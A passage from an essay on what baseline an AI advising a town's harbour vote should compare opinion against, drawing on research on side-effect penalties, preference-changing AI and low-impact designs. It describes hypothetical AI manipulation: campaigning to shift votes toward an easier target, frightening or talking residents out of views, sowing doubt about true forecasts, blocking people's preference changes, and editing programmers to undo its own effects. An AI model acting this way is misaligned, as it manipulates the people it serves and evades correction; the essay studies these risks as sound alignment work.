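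Offsetting can also be desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it. Stepwise inaction with rollouts penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and doesn't remove the penalty when it closes the door. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to close the door, but also encourages the agent on the vase belt to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that separates the two cases. They propose using a causal model of the task, so that the agent leaves the consequences of its goal alone (the vase is safe) but undoes the effects of the steps it took to get there (the door is open). They can formalise this for tasks with a clear end point, but not for tasks that earn rewards along the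 way.

Timing is a rougher way to separate them. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that undoing a recent change is often harmless or useful, while undoing an old one may do severe harm because people have made decisions based on it. They suggest letting the agent offset within a short window. In the town, the AI might send a leaflet in March that makes the marina sound certain, and a boatbuilder might take a ten-year lease because of it. A correction in the same week would have spared her the lease, but a campaign in November to return opinion to where it would have been could ruin her.

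Small actions with large effects pose another difficulty. The usual example is a robot that eventually changes the weather by crossing a field. Lindner and colleagues explain that in such an environment every action takes the world far from the baseline, so a high β leads the agent to do nothing. If the designers lower β until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the distant consequences for which it will be penalized.

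Opinion in a small town is similarly sensitive. One resident hears about the sea wall from the AI and mentions it in the pub, and within a month hundreds of people hold slightly different views than they otherwise would have. A designer can reduce the problem by measuring something coarser, such as each option's share of the vote. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also recommend comparing probabilities instead of single histories. The designer would then ask how likely each result is with and without the AI, averaging over the chance events that would have happened anyway.

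Neither remedy separates good changes from bad ones. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A penalty on changes of opinion has the same defect, because it is as large when the AI teaches residents something true as when it wears them down.

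Recent work still uses or builds on these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses stepwise inaction in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one layout, an agent with only a task reward and a side-effect penalty left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued the trapped person in 0.3% of episodes. Leaving the person in the vat did not depart from the baseline, because an idle agent would have done the same. Adding a separate reward for empathy raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

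*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also compares the world with an agent to the world where nobody deploys it, but by how good the two worlds are instead of how different they are. An agent's performance is detrimental if it falls below the value the world would have reached without the agent. An agent can change a great deal without penalty as long as the result is better, so it has no reason to stop customers from eating sushi or to put vases back on belts. However, this approach defines "better" by a fixed set of preferences, and an AI that advises voters can change those preferences.

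### From vases to votes

To carry the baselines over to opinion, we need a model in which people's minds are among the things an AI can change. Carroll and colleagues provide one, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. A standard Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects how a person evaluates events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and one rule determines how the world and the person change together:

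T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s_{t+1} and the person to cognitive state θ_{t+1}, given their current states and the AI's action.

As the baseline for influence, Carroll and colleagues use a do-nothing policy, π_noop. In this model, natural drift is the range of paths that θ could take under that policy, together with their probabilities. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

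P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π_noop)

This definition applies an inaction baseline to people's minds. It is deliberately broad, so teaching someone algebra is influence just as much as lying to them is. It also depends on there being such a thing as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice.

The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues say it seems easy to adapt to a group by having the changing reward functions represent the group's aggregated preferences. For the harbour, θ could list how every resident currently ranks the three options, and the vote would pick a winner from those rankings. Designers would have to decide whether to compare the rankings or the winner with the baseline. If the AI moves 200 residents from the port to the marina and 200 from the marina to the port, it has influenced 400 people without changing the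 totals.

The side-effect baselines now line up with the baselines for opinion.

| Baseline for side effects | What the actual world is compared with | Baseline for opinion | What counts as the town's will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world on the day of deployment | Frozen opinion | What residents wanted on that day |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | No AI | What they would decide had the AI been silent from the start |
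| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | The world if the agent stopped acting now | Restart | What they would decide if the AI fell silent now |
| An active default, such as "follow the road" | The world if the agent had followed that default | Neutral AI | What they would decide had the AI informed them without favouring any answer |

The neutral-AI baseline matches none of the three that Krakovna and colleagues tested. A neutral AI answers questions all year, so the baseline world includes a lot of AI activity. This baseline most resembles the car that follows the road, and it is similarly hard to define.

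Other researchers have also proposed active defaults. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects against a null action, but also gives the agent a safe default that people fix in advance. This default is the action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. For instance, if a resident asked an AI to object to a planning application, it might draft the letter and leave her to send it. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of baseline open and suggests that the right comparison depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but a human tutor may be the better standard for an educational one.

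The parallel is limited because a changed mind can be an improvement, whereas a broken vase is nearly always a loss. The residents, unlike objects, may well also have an opinion about which baseline the designers should use.

### Serving a baseline and staying close to it

A side-effect penalty uses its baseline as a limit. The agent gets its task from somewhere else, and the penalty keeps the world near the baseline while the agent works. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual construction uses a baseline as a target, because it takes the task from the baseline world. An AI with a no-AI target builds the harbour the town would have chosen without it, while an AI with a no-AI limit carries out the actual vote but has to keep opinion close to what it would have been without the AI.

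Carroll and colleagues compare an objective of each type. Their "natural shifts" objective is a target. At each step, it scores what the AI does by the preferences the person would have had by then under natural drift:

maximise E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

The "constrained real-time" objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment, but allows only policies that leave the natural drift of those preferences unchanged. This constraint is so strict that doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples.

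A looser limit allows some influence and caps the amount. *Constructive Alignment* calls this bounded influence and measures it as

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π_0])

which is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, and under a reference policy, π_0. One cap applies to Δ at each step, to prevent sudden shifts, and another applies to its total over time, to prevent slow ones from adding up.

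Applied to a town, this measure could miss the AI's influence because it averages over outcomes. Suppose residents would be evenly split between the port and the marina without the AI, and the AI again tosses a coin to choose which option to campaign for. Even if 80% of residents end up supporting the chosen option, expected support for each option is still 50%, so Δ is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions, so it would count the coin-toss campaign as influence.

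Interference and offsetting both come from using a baseline as a limit. With frozen opinion as the limit, the AI has to keep the town near the views it held on the first day. When the catch collapses and residents start to favour the ferry terminal, the AI can reduce its penalty by interfering to talk them out of it, even though it didn't cause the collapse. With a no-AI limit, the AI has no reason to resist that shift, because it would have happened anyway. But suppose the AI has told residents about the appendix that forecasts a recovery. They wouldn't have known about the forecast without the AI, so it can get closer to the baseline by making them doubt it. This offsetting would destroy knowledge, much as offsetting destroys a vase in the vase belt example.

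A restart limit removes the reward for undoing old influence, but it also discourages the AI from correcting its mistakes. If the AI's leaflet in May gave the wrong price for a mooring, opinion in June already reflects the error. A correction would move opinion away from where it would be if the AI said nothing, so the limit would penalize the correction too.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a process that resembles interference, although nobody in it intends to hold opinion back. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values. Using the assistant pulls the user towards that average, while the values that would suit the user's surroundings keep changing. For one user in steadily changing surroundings, the number of steps by which the user's values trail behind settles at

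lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from the surroundings. With the model's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant exerts no pull. Raising the pull to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps. As λ approaches zero, the assistant's picture of the user hardly changes, and the lag grows without limit. An assistant that held people to their opinions on the day of deployment would be at that extreme. In a simulation of a sudden large change, users with a weak pull recovered quickly while those with a strong one stayed stuck. The model assumes both the pull and the existence of a best set of values, so it illustrates how such a lag could arise but gives no evidence of its size in real towns.

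A limit also leaves the original incentive in place and only penalizes acting on it. In an invented example, the AI expects to score 60 if the port wins and 90 if the marina wins, and a campaign would raise the marina's chances by 30 percentage points at the port's expense. The campaign is then worth 9 points to the AI. If it moves opinion by 6 units, the AI will campaign when β is 1 and the penalty is 6, but not when β is 2 and the penalty is 12. With either β, the AI would also be penalized for publishing an honest fact sheet that moves opinion by 6 units, with no gain in score to offset the penalty. Finding a good β may be difficult too. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers who start with a high value and lower it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

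With a target, the campaign's 9 points disappear, because campaigning can't change what residents would have chosen in the baseline world. The AI also has no reason to block natural drift or undo what people have learned just to keep opinion near the baseline. It can still gain by changing people's minds if that makes the target easier to reach.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. An AI that serves the preferences he would have under natural drift therefore motivates him to take up poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he would still want to be one if it had left him alone. The AI wasn't rewarded for changing what Derek wants, but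 it did so as a side effect of pursuing his original ambition.

Suppose the target in the harbour is the ferry terminal, and the best site is covered by sheds that belong to fishing families. The AI could offer the families more money or redesign the terminal around the sheds. It could also persuade them over the autumn that they never enjoyed fishing, and if that is the easiest way to clear the site, the target gives the AI no reason to avoid it. The designers could add a limit to prevent this, but they would have to choose a baseline for the limit too, and the AI would again have reasons to interfere or offset. A limit based on inaction would also protect any drift in preferences that would have happened without the AI. *Constructive Alignment* considers such a baseline insufficient where people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction or discrimination.

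## Opinion frozen on the day of deployment

The frozen-opinion baseline is the easiest to build. The council holds a ballot on the harbour the morning it switches on its AI, and instructs the AI to follow the result from then on, even if residents' opinions later change.

Freezing opinion on the day of deployment only requires the town to count votes, while every other candidate requires somebody to work out how people would have voted in circumstances that never arose. A full ballot is safer than a poll, because a random sample of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about three points either way, which could hide the winner of a close contest. The AI can't alter the result afterwards, because the vote is recorded before the AI is deployed. Residents can also check the result. A fishing family that suspects the AI of pursuing the wrong target can ask to see the ballot papers, whereas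 an argument about a hypothetical vote soon becomes an argument about somebody's statistical model.

These strengths depend on when the council records opinion. If the supplier ran a three-month trial first, the AI has already shaped the opinion the council is about to record. Whoever picks the date can also influence the result, because a ballot held just after a record catch may favour the port.

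### Serving the first self

Carroll and colleagues analyse this baseline for a single person, as the initial-reward objective:

maximise E[Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

Here θ0 is the person's initial cognitive state, and R_θ0 is the corresponding reward function. The AI uses R_θ0 to score all its actions throughout the period, even if the person's views change.

Developers may already be using something like this baseline without having chosen it. They commonly train a model of what people want, then train the AI to score well against that model. On one reading, this freezes people's preferences as they were when the developers collected their data. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way on the preferences of Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question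 them later.

The appeal of the initial-reward objective is clearest with Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy content at each of ten steps. If Bob rates each step as he is at that moment, the total is 800 (−100 once, then +100 nine times). The initial-reward objective uses only Bob's ratings from before he saw any of the content. He then rates every exposure at −100, including those he would later enjoy, so the total is −1,000 and the AI doesn't show him the content.

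But this depends on Bob starting out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the developers record his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content at every step. In the model, one step without it would return him to his earlier views. If he did return to them, the AI would convert him again, because the record still contains the ratings he gave as a believer.

A town could be in the believer's position on the day of deployment. Suppose the marina's developer pays for a persuasive chatbot campaign in the week before the ballot. The effects of such campaigns mostly fade within months, so many residents would have gone back to supporting the port by autumn if left alone. Freezing opinion at deployment would preserve their January votes and make a temporary effect permanent.

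The council can't use the model to identify a day when opinion is undistorted. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she hates being nudged, but once she is energised she wants the nudges to continue. If the trainer follows the preferences it recorded while she was on the couch, it never nudges her. Many people would want to protect Bob's first opinion but let Diana's change.

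Derek, the would-be poet, fares no better when the AI serves his initial preferences than when it serves the preferences he would have had without it. The AI again pushes him into a life that turns him against poetry, and he rates that life at −10 at every step, for a total of −200 after twenty steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct cases where the later self is arbitrarily unhappy.

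They also give an example in which the AI raises a person's target so that he reaches his original one. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three, so that he drinks two. His original self would score this at 0, which is perfect. His present self scores it at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Before the AI intervened, his score was only −1. They admit that the example is rather implausible, but something similar could happen in a town. If the port needs volunteers to repair the quay, and residents do half of what they promise, the AI could frighten them into promising twice as much.

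### Lock-in and the trouble with updating

Lock-in means holding a group to values it would otherwise have abandoned. In its mild form, the AI keeps acting on the opinions recorded at deployment after the group's opinions have changed. For example, the residents may come to want a ferry terminal while the AI still gives them a well-run fishing port.

An AI can also have a reason to stop people changing at all. This happens when it needs their cooperation, as in Carroll and colleagues' version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A robot and a person make onion soup, and the person's reward is

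change in score + θ × (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plates delivered)

The person starts at θ = 0, so apart from the score, they care only about delivering plates. But doing a job makes them like it more. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

The person wanders into a far corner of the kitchen and notices that they could put an onion in a pot on the way back. This would take almost no effort and would raise the score. It would also move θ to one half, and the person would then prefer a plan with more onion work and fewer plates. The robot serves the person's initial preferences, which give no credit for onions beyond their effect on the score, so it blocks the person from delivering the onion.

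The robot interferes because the person's new tastes would lead them to deliver fewer plates, not because a side-effect penalty applies to changes in θ. An AI serving a frozen vote for the port could likewise gain by cancelling a trial ferry service if residents who enjoyed working on the ferry would stop crewing the fishing boats.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that taking a new record every so often would solve the problem, because a person whom the AI has kept in one state may ask to stay there. Bob, who believes in conspiracy theories, would request more conspiracy content if asked again after a year of it.

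Re-recording opinion also lets the AI's influence into the record. In an invented example, the first ballot gives the port 58% and the marina 42%. Each year the AI's leaflets and conversations move three points of the vote to the marina. The port's share falls to 55%, then 52%, and on the fourth ballot the marina wins with 51%. The council counts every ballot honestly, and the AI cannot change its target between ballots. The shift is an accident if the AI plans only as far as the next ballot, but an AI that plans further ahead has a reason to cause it, because an easier target will raise its score in later years.

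A longer interval between ballots reduces this problem but increases lock-in. With a very short interval, the record is nearly the same as current opinion, which the AI can influence freely. The council could silence the AI for some months before each new ballot to give its influence time to fade, but any views residents had permanently adopted would remain.

### Six decades of opinion on one question

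Long-running surveys give some idea of how far a frozen record could fall behind public opinion. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and White people in 1958, when the company first asked. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, 20% approved. Approval jumped from 48% to 64% in 1997, then reached 87% in 2013 and 94% in 2021.

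If an AI had been advising a state legislature on marriage law since 1958, with public opinion frozen at that date, it would still have opposed interracial marriage in 2021, when a majority of Americans had approved of it for 24 years. It would also have opposed it if opinion had been frozen in 1968. Gallup describes a similar gradual change in Americans' willingness to vote for a Black presidential candidate. The idea was unpopular in the 1950s, and now almost all Americans say they would.

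Approval in 1968 also differed by race, with 56% of non-White adults already approving compared with 17% of White adults. If national opinion had been frozen then, the majority would have kept overruling the people the restriction affected most.

Some of the change came from younger people replacing older ones. Approval among adults aged 50 and over rose from 27% in 1991 to 91% in 2021, but the members of that group had changed, since someone who was 25 in the first survey was 55 in the second. After sixty years, most of the people bound by a frozen record of opinion would have had no say in it.

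This is an easy case because hardly anyone now prefers the earlier opinion. Had approval fallen from 94% to 4%, freezing opinion would have preserved a view that most readers share. Freezing blocks changes for the better and for the worse, so the series is a good argument against treating any one day's opinion as final, but it gives little reason to trust whatever opinion comes later.

### Verdicts, values and procedures

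A poll records answers only to the questions somebody thought to ask. An AI that had frozen Gallup's findings in 1957 would have had no figure on interracial marriage. In the harbour case, an energy company might offer in May to pay for a base to service offshore wind turbines, which wasn't among the three options on the January ballot.

Residents also learn things after the ballot. The catch might collapse, or a structural survey might find that the sea wall won't last. Someone who voted for the port in January was voting for a port that still had fish, and the ballot doesn't record what they would have wanted if the fish were gone.

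The initial-reward objective hides this problem because R_θ0 assigns a score to every situation in the model, including ones the person has never thought about, while a ballot records only a choice among the options printed on it. Because θ0 includes beliefs, freezing it also freezes people's mistakes. If residents wrongly believed in January that the sea wall was sound, the AI would keep evaluating plans as if it were. The council therefore has to decide which part of opinion to freeze before freezing it.

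Freezing the verdict is the simplest choice. The port won, so the AI builds it whether or not there are fish. This version keeps every advantage of the sealed ballot, but it cannot deal with the wind company.

The council could instead freeze residents' values and let the facts change. In January it would ask people which plan they preferred and what they wanted from the harbour. After the catch collapsed, the AI would work out which plan now best fit those values. The target would become the ferry terminal if most port voters had cared about steady local jobs, but it might remain the port if they had wanted to see fishing boats from their windows. The AI could assess the wind base in the same way.

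This is more sensible, but it gives up much of what made a frozen record attractive. Somebody has to infer a decision that residents never made, and residents can no longer check the target by counting ballot papers. The AI may also regain some influence if it supplies the updated facts, since it could report the collapse of the catch promptly and leave the forecast of recovery in the appendix. Facts and values are also hard to separate. Some of the opposition to interracial marriage in 1958 may have rested on false beliefs that better information would have removed, and some of it probably didn't, but the poll figure doesn't show how much of each there was.

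The remaining option is to freeze only the decision procedure, meaning who may vote, how the ballot is worded and how votes are counted. The definition of collective will already holds the procedure fixed in every baseline, so this adds no protection against persuasion. It does prevent the AI, or anyone else, from changing the result by changing the rules. The marriage series shows how much a counting rule can matter. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more Americans disapproved than approved until 1983, and that approval passed 50% only in 1997. A vote that ignored the undecided would have switched to approval about fourteen years earlier than one that required the support of half of all adults.

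### Whether the first day is neutral

A council might defend the frozen record as neutral because it takes residents as they were and adds nothing. Legal scholars have debated a similar claim for decades. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working hours, and until 1937 it rejected various other laws meant to protect workers. In his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a different diagnosis from the usual complaint that the judges were too activist. As Bernstein (2003) summarises it in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the Court's main error was to treat market ordering under the common law as part of nature, when it was really a legal construct, and then use it as the baseline for deciding whether the state had interfered.

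Historians of the Court may dispute how well this describes the judges. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) praised Bernstein's article and said that his own article was not a work of legal history, but he maintained that common-law baselines were closely tied to the Court's narrow view of what states could regulate. The harbour example depends only on the conceptual point that people can mistake an arrangement produced by earlier decisions for the absence of any decision.

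Sunstein applies this to opinions as well as property. In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a critical review of Sunstein's 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*, Bennett quotes Sunstein's definition of "status quo neutrality". The definition lists existing preferences, along with wealth and legal entitlements, among the things people wrongly treat as a neutral baseline. Sunstein's reason is that law influences what people want. Residents may love the fishing port partly because the council subsidised the fleet for forty years. If so, serving their January opinion would extend the effect of those subsidies. That may be right, but the council would have to defend it with a reason other than neutrality.

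There is also psychological evidence that people favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose the combination they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose their own and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. If harbour residents are similar, the port has an advantage in the January ballot merely because it is already there, and freezing the result preserves that advantage.

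Bostrom and Ord reserve the term "status quo bias" for an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Someone who has grown fond of the quay may be responding sensibly to that fondness. To detect the bias, they propose the reversal test, which applies when people think that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they have to explain why the present level is better than anything nearby. When a quantity can take many values, usually only a few are better than those around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

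It is hard to see how anyone could show that residents' understanding of the engineers' reports in January was at the best level for deciding about harbours. Somebody who objects to an AI raising that understanding, because it would change the vote and make the decision worse, would presumably also object to lowering it. They would then have to explain why the January level was best.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version for people who accept this but worry about the disruption of changing. In it, a poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment makes up for the loss. Years later the poison clears, and people are about to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this, which suggests that people don't object to the higher intelligence itself.

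Suppose the town library where residents read the reports floods, and the AI's summaries make up for the loss. When the library reopens, residents will understand more than they did in January, and nobody would ask the council to keep it shut to keep the vote from changing.

The test is limited as an argument against freezing because it concerns quantities that vary by degrees, and the choice between a port, a terminal and a marina doesn't. It also concerns consequences, so a defender of the frozen record can agree that January's opinion was nothing special and still say that it belonged to the residents, while December's may partly belong to the AI. Bostrom and Ord accept that keeping the status quo is sometimes justified, for instance when switching would be very expensive or disruptive, or when the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

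Stability is one such justification. Bennett points out that Sunstein, though he criticizes the status quo, defends private property because secure expectations help people to plan and invest, and because they give citizens some independence from the state. A frozen verdict has similar benefits. Once the verdict favors the port, a skipper can take out a loan for a new boat without worrying that next month's leaflets will persuade people to replace her berth with a swimming pool. But this is a reason to change course slowly and to compensate people who relied on the old plan. It grows weaker as the benefits of changing accumulate, because the disruption happens only once.

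Prior consent is another reason to hold people to an earlier opinion. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. The case for refusing is that she foresaw she would change her mind and gave an instruction about it, whether or not her first preference was wiser or more neutral. Residents could do the same by voting, before the council switches the AI on, to be bound by that day's result. Without such a vote, they have only said what they want for the harbour, and it would be hard to justify treating this as permission to ignore them later.

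Even explicit consent covers only the people who gave it and the circumstances they had in mind. If the town will finish building its harbour in two years, that consent may cover nearly everyone affected and nearly everything that happens. If the AI is still running the quays in thirty years, many of the people living beside them will have been children when the town consented, or not yet born.

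## A world with no AI, from the start or from now on

Unlike a frozen record, a no-AI baseline allows for residents continuing to change their minds. But the council first has to decide what "no AI" means, because it could refer to three quite different versions of the town.

In one world, nobody ever invented AI. Residents have no chatbots on their phones. The forecast in the marine survey's appendix may not exist if the scientists used machine learning to produce it, and there may be no marina plan if the developer made his money in software. In another, AI is widely used, but the council's system never came on because the installation failed. In the last, the system is running and residents can see it on the council's website, but it never sends anyone a message.

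The earlier the change, the harder it is to work out what would have followed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of acting. People could ask it how likely an event is if its own output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes the output immediately. That assumption can be false, but it must be consistent with the system's training data. The probability of an event given an assumption is the probability of both divided by the probability of the assumption, so if the data rule the assumption out, the calculation divides by zero and any answer could appear valid. Assuming a deleted message contradicts almost none of the data, but assuming a present-day town in a world that never had AI contradicts a great deal of it, so this reading is of little practical use to the council.

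### A start signal that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the most careful construction of a world where the system never came on. They want an AI that pursues a goal without changing anything else of importance, so they need a world to compare it with. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the probability of each possible future given that the signal doesn't arrive. The blockage can be as rare as the designers like, as long as it is possible, so the council almost certainly gets a working system and still has a well-defined world without one.

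The gas also removes a bias. Suppose the designers left it out and asked what happens when a town like this one has no AI system. In an invented example, nine in ten such towns lack one because the council is broke, and the tenth lacks one because its order was lost in the post. Broke towns vote for the marina because it brings in tax revenue, and the others vote for the ferry terminal. Conditioning on "no AI" then makes the marina the target with probability 0.9, even though the lack of an AI didn't cause anyone to prefer the marina and was only a sign that the council was broke. A random blockage in a gas is unrelated to the council's finances, so the target is the ferry terminal.

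The philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals also gives the ferry terminal as the town's choice, but for a different reason. It counts "if the AI had been off, the town would have chosen the terminal" as true if the town chooses the terminal in the possible worlds most like ours where the AI is off. The nearest such world keeps the council's healthy budget and changes something small, such as one signal in one wire. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this kind of reading as an alternative for designers who care about what the AI causes and not what its presence indicates, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

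Even with the gas, the baseline may not stay free of the AI for long. If the system fails to start on Monday, the engineers will check the wire and try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out. Given ¬X, the AI then starts a day late and sends nearly all the same leaflets. The designers can stipulate that nobody tries again, but then they must explain why engineers with a working system would leave it off for a year. Perhaps the council sold it, or a scandal stopped the town from using it. Each explanation could affect the harbour vote differently, and it isn't obvious which of these worlds is nearest to ours.

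A silent system has the opposite problem, because everybody knows it is there. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend sealing the AI in a box to hide whether it is on, rather than to confine it. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions and not from the news that it exists. A system that answers residents' questions can't be hidden this way. *The mathematics of reduced impact* argues that the social disturbance matters mainly for the first few runs, because once such AIs are in general use, one more run changes little. That probably holds for the town's newspaper, which would lose interest in a silent council chatbot if every council had one. But if AI systems are that common, switching off the council's still leaves many others running.

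### When other systems answer instead

Suppose residents ask the chatbots on their phones instead and learn about the fish forecast from one of them. The port may then win in the world where only the council's system is missing, while the ferry terminal wins in a world with no AI at all.

The choice between them depends on what the council is worried about. If it wants to stop a system from shaping a vote that system will carry out, a phone chatbot is like a newspaper, an outside source that may be biased but has no stake in the council's score. If the council is worried about machine persuasion in general, the baseline should exclude phone chatbots too. The first concern is narrower and closer to the original problem of a system with a stake in the vote it influences.

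The replacement could also be a copy of the same system. If the signal fails and the supplier starts a spare, the spare has the same incentives and may also campaign for the marina, in which case the marina wins in the baseline world too. If the baseline is used as a limit, the first copy's campaign then appears to have no effect, because the town would have chosen the marina anyway. If the baseline is used as a target, the marina counts as the town's will. Formally, the first copy cannot influence this target, because nothing it does can change how the spare would have behaved. But both copies run the same program, so training that makes one campaign for the marina makes the other do so in the baseline world.

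Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing each AI to consider only worlds where the others are off. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Alice considers only the case where Bob is off and the laser misses, so she can give the correct coordinate and still count as having a low impact. Bob reasons the same way, and together they deflect the asteroid. In the town's case, each system would treat all the others as silent, which would also remove the spare copy from the baseline.

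The method works only if the systems can't observe each other. If Alice and Bob are robots that can meet, each has to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on, and their behaviour is likely to become undefined. A council system that reads residents' messages has much the same problem, because other chatbots will have helped to write some of those messages.

Another of their designs puts a substitute in the box, such as a person or a simpler chatbot, which writes the message if the AI stays off. A council without an AI might hire a press officer to answer questions about the harbour. This baseline is realistic, but it makes the target depend on whom the council would have hired, since press officers with different interests in the harbour may lead residents to choose different winners.

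### Following natural drift, or holding people to it

Once the designers have chosen a reading of "no AI", they can use it as a target or as a limit. Carroll and colleagues use it as a target in their natural-shifts objective, which averages over the preferences a person might have had at each step without the AI.

This baseline improves on frozen opinion when the opinions people held on the first day would not have lasted. If Bob is already a believer when the AI arrives but would have become a sceptic without it, his preferences as a believer count only for the first step. Every later step is scored by the preferences he would have had as a sceptic, so the AI may show him one conspiracy video but then stops. Similarly, if a developer's advertising campaign won the January ballot for the marina but its effects would have worn off by autumn, its influence on the AI's target also fades by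 then.

The averaging can produce a harbour that no version of the town would have chosen. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the AI the town had a 60% chance of coming to want the terminal and a 40% chance of still wanting the port. Each version of the town gives its own plan 10 points and the other plan 0, and both give 7 points to a small port with a ferry berth. The terminal scores 6 on average, the port 4 and the compromise 7, so the AI builds the compromise.

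A person who has never used the AI can also be a poor judge of what it does. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which soon makes them distrust the recommendations. A user who had seen no clickbait would still trust the recommendations and rate the next piece highly. Natural shifts scores the AI by that user's ratings, so the AI can keep showing clickbait to a real user who is sick of it.

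Their constrained objective uses the baseline as a limit:

maximise E[Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})], subject to P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π) = P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π_noop)

The condition, in which π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, leaves natural drift unchanged. It rules out converting Bob and pushing Derek into poetry. It also rules out nudging Diana off her couch, because being energised is a cognitive state too.

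The constraint is tight because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If the AI tells a resident when the next council meeting is, she has a new belief. If it mends the sea wall without telling anyone, people who walk past feel safer. Almost anything useful changes somebody's θ, which is why inaction is the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Designers could loosen the constraint by applying it only to each option's chance of winning the vote. The AI could then answer questions as long as those chances stayed the same.

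A capable AI could also meet such a constraint by cancelling its own effects. Arbital's *Low impact* lists this danger under "stasis incentives". In its example, developers ask an AI to cure cancer with minimal impact, and it edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had not acted.

Both objectives forgo any improvement in people's views beyond what would have happened anyway. Under natural shifts, residents who have read the appendix get the harbour they would have wanted if they had never heard of the appendix. The constrained objective may stop the AI from telling residents about the appendix at all.

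### What a world without the AI still contains

Removing the AI leaves every other influence on the vote in place, including unfair ones. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, champion debaters moved people's opinions by more than eight points with no AI involved. If the marina's developer can afford debaters like that and the fishing families can't, the no-AI baseline favours the marina.

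Suppose the developer posts a leaflet that falsely claims the port loses a million pounds a year. Residents ask the AI, which shows them the accounts, and they vote for the port. Without the AI, most of them would have believed the leaflet and voted for the marina. An AI that must follow the decision the town would have made without AI would therefore build the marina, even though the residents know the claim is false and want the port.

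Ignorance has a similar effect even when nobody lies. In the no-AI world, the fish forecast stays in an appendix that few people open, so the baseline favours whichever option looks best to people who haven't read it. The baseline also favours people who are already well informed or can pay for advice, because a free assistant would have narrowed their advantage.

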